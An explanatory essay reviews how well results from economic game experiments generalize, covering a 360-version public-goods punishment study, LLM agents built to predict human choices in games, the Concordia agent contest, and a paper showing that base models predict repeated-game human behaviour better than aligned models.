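This is compatible with Huber and colleagues' finding that even the direction of an effect could change, because whether a direction holds depends on how large the average effect is compared with the spread around it. If the average is twice τ, about 98% of true effects have the same sign as the average, but if it is half of τ, as in the competition study, only about 70% do. The effect of a rule change that greatly alters people's incentives is therefore more likely to keep its direction elsewhere than a slight influence on moral behaviour. The two studies also varied different things, and Holzmeister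 and colleagues' figures suggest that changing the population usually matters less than changing the design.

### Punishment in 360 versions of a game

The 45 competition experiments differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which differences mattered. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the rules to study whether groups do better when members can pay to reduce each other's earnings.

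Punishment can deter people from living off others' contributions, but it also destroys money. Suppose that each coin a player contributes becomes two coins for the group, and that a player can spend one coin to take three from someone else. Each coin contributed then adds one coin to the group's total and each punishment removes four, so a punishment must lead to four more coins in contributions for the group to break even.

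Alsobay and colleagues described each game by 14 features, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), whether players could chat and whether they knew when the game would end. They ran each selected combination of the other features with and without punishment. The first wave covered 160 combinations, spread evenly over the possible range, with one group for each version. The second covered 20 new combinations chosen at random, with 8 to 12 groups for each version. In total, 7,100 people took part online. As in the example with ten designs, the first wave measured each game less precisely to cover more games.

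Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. Average earnings, however, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. The second drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

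The averages hide large differences between games. In the second wave, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one game and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The true range of effects is probably narrower, because the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise estimates partly reflect chance. Alsobay and colleagues attribute only 37% of the variation between the second-wave results to real differences between games.

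To find out which features mattered, they fitted a statistical model to the first wave. It predicts a group's earnings with punishment from the features of the game and from earnings in the version without punishment. They then shuffled one feature at a time among the second-wave games and measured how much worse the predictions became. Some of the results were:

| Feature shuffled | Increase in prediction error |
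|---|---|
| Whether players can communicate | 60% |
| Whether money starts in private accounts or in the common fund | 18% |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Whether players can reward each other | 4.6% |
| Damage done by punishment relative to its cost | About 0% |

Communication mattered most, and it consistently made punishment more beneficial. The strength of punishment, which many earlier experiments had studied, hardly mattered for prediction.

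The effects of several features depended on other features. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk. Starting with the money in the common fund, which changes only the framing, helped when players could withdraw any amount but hurt when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. A researcher who tested this framing in only one format would have predicted the wrong direction for the other. The model estimated these combined effects from 160 pairs of games, each played once, so they need further testing.

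The model explained 53% of the variation in earnings across the 20 new games, measured against a baseline of always guessing the first-wave average. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results. The academics' average forecast explained 2% of the variation and the laypeople's 5%. None of the 553 people did better than the model.

With only 20 games, the model's lead over the academics is uncertain, and the margin of error just includes zero. The model was also the best of five that the researchers tried, so its score may be slightly inflated. More importantly, the new games had the same 14 features as the earlier ones, within the same ranges, and similar participants. The result shows that researchers can predict new games within the ranges they have already tested, but not how well they could predict a game with a rule that none of the 360 versions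 included.

### Predicting new games

A model can fit one game well by learning something true only of that game. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, illustrate this with a dictator game in which people give away between $6 and $9 of $20. A language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would match these choices, but the instruction makes no sense if there is only $5 to divide. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might also match them, and make reasonable offers with $5. Testing on held-back $20 data would not distinguish the two instructions, because both would pass, so the researcher needs to test them in a different game.

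*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022) studies how well the predictions of economic and machine-learning models transfer from one domain to another. Manning and Horton use a similar framework. They define a large family of games, draw some at random, and compare the predictions with what people do. Because the draw is random, the average accuracy in the sample is a fair estimate of the average across the whole family. It doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in any particular game, or in games outside the family.

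For their own agents, Manning and Horton started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who expects a request of 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a player's request is a clue to how many steps ahead they thought. Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to think different numbers of steps ahead, and looked for the mixture of copies that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested that mixture on other versions of the game.

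In four new games with amounts from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, the agents' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without such instructions. Agents built for comparison, based on historical figures and on personality types, sometimes matched people's choices in one version but failed in others.

For the largest test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games from a family of 883,320 that differed in the available choices, the bonus and how players earned money. Some of the games in the family rewarded cooperation and others were purely competitive. The test had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without instructions, and 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium prediction did.

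The agents also gave those choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model did. In that standard theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. The agents' instructions used much the same idea, so the language model must have added something in applying it to each new game. But the games were all derived from one game, and people played without any experience of it. The results therefore give little indication of how well such agents would predict choices in the fifth round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

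### Agents among unfamiliar partners

Developers face a similar problem when they want AI agents to cooperate in situations the agents have not practised. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, in which 25 teams wrote software to guide a language model through social situations. For example, workers had to decide whether to join a strike, merchants haggled over prices, and reality show contestants talked before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

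Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the teams' agents on 14 others. These used the same five types of situation with different times, places, group sizes and partners. In some, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, while in others the agent joined characters that had their own habits.

The average score was 0.43, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple comparison agent designed to act rationally. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. However, every team had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to give a relevant answer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do now.

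Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, an agent's scores on a few familiar games may be a poor guide to how it will do in others. But some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners, so they may have been harder.

### Alignment training and the prediction of people

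Manning and Horton used a model that had gone through alignment training, as almost all researchers who simulate people with AI do. A language model first learns to continue text, and the result is called a base model. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that this training can make a model better or worse at predicting people, depending on the game.

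The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. They gave each model the rules and the record of a real game up to the point where a person had to choose, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. The model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices won the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the valid choices, and pairs in which neither reached a correlation of 0.3.

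People made 10,050 decisions in the repeated games. In one, players took turns proposing how to divide a sum. In another, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's messages about quality. In a third, players negotiated a price. The last group consisted of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The table gives the number of pairs in which each type of model predicted better.

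| Human decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models won by almost ten to one. In one-shot games with two players and two options, aligned models won by about four to one and led in all 12 types tested.

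The reversal also appeared within the repeated games:

| Game | Round 1, base to aligned | Later rounds, base to aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Price negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The aligned models' lead in round 1 is statistically significant only in bargaining. The change after round 1 is clear in all three games.

The size of the base models' advantage varied by game, which the number of wins does not show. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically higher than its aligned partner's by 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. The tiny p-values exaggerate the certainty because the pairs are not independent: 32 of the 120 belong to the Qwen family, and some base models share an aligned partner. However, the base models'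 advantage in repeated games was consistent across model families.

The one-shot result is less secure than the others. The paper's appendix lists every pair's correlation with human choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. By the stated rule, the researchers should have excluded all of these pairs, yet they report results for 71. The appendix may contain an error, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the score of 57 to 14 deserves caution. The lottery result does not have this problem, since many of its correlations are above 0.5.

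### What could explain the reversal

Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training makes models expect people to behave as theory recommends. This improves the models' predictions when people do behave roughly that way, as they often do in simple one-shot choices, but worsens them once a game has a history, because people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. In support, they report that people's choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium prediction, and that the aligned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium than the base models' were.

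The results fairly convincingly rule out two simpler explanations, that the prompt format caused the difference and that alignment training just damaged the models' general abilities. Base models still won about five to one in repeated games when both models read identical prompts, whether as plain text or in the aligned model's chat format. Aligned models did better on the lotteries, which is evidence against a general loss of ability.

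Aligned models may do well on one-shot games partly because these are standard textbook material, as Shapira and colleagues accept, but familiarity with the game cannot be the whole explanation. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a textbook game too, and base models predicted it better. In bargaining, the kind of model that predicted better changed after round 1, although the game stayed the same. The payoffs in the one-shot games were also computer-generated, so a model could recognise the type of game but could hardly have memorised the answer. Familiarity with the standard answer to a one-shot game might still play a part.

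Base models may also be good at continuing a pattern. Once a record contains several rounds, a model can predict that a player who has cooperated five times will do so again, without using any information about reciprocity or revenge. This could explain much of the base models' lead in persuasion and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The explanation fits bargaining and price negotiation less well, because accepting an offer ends those games. A player's earlier answers are therefore all refusals, and a model that copied them would always predict another refusal. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the base models with a rule that repeats each player's last choice. They could also shuffle the earlier rounds and see whether the base models' predictions get worse.

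The paper's explanation also uses "normative" to mean both what people approve of, which alignment training rewards, and what equilibrium theory prescribes. The two conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where people may approve of cooperation but equilibrium theory prescribes defection. A bias towards approved behaviour would not obviously bring a model's predictions closer to equilibrium. Aligned models may instead be better at following instructions and working out what a new table of payoffs implies. That would help most when there is no history to use, and it would also explain the lottery results.

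One-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas could separate these two explanations. If alignment training makes models expect approved behaviour, aligned models should predict more cooperation than their base versions. If it makes them better at reading payoffs, they should predict more defection when the gain from defecting is large, and change their predictions when the researcher swaps the payoffs of the two options.
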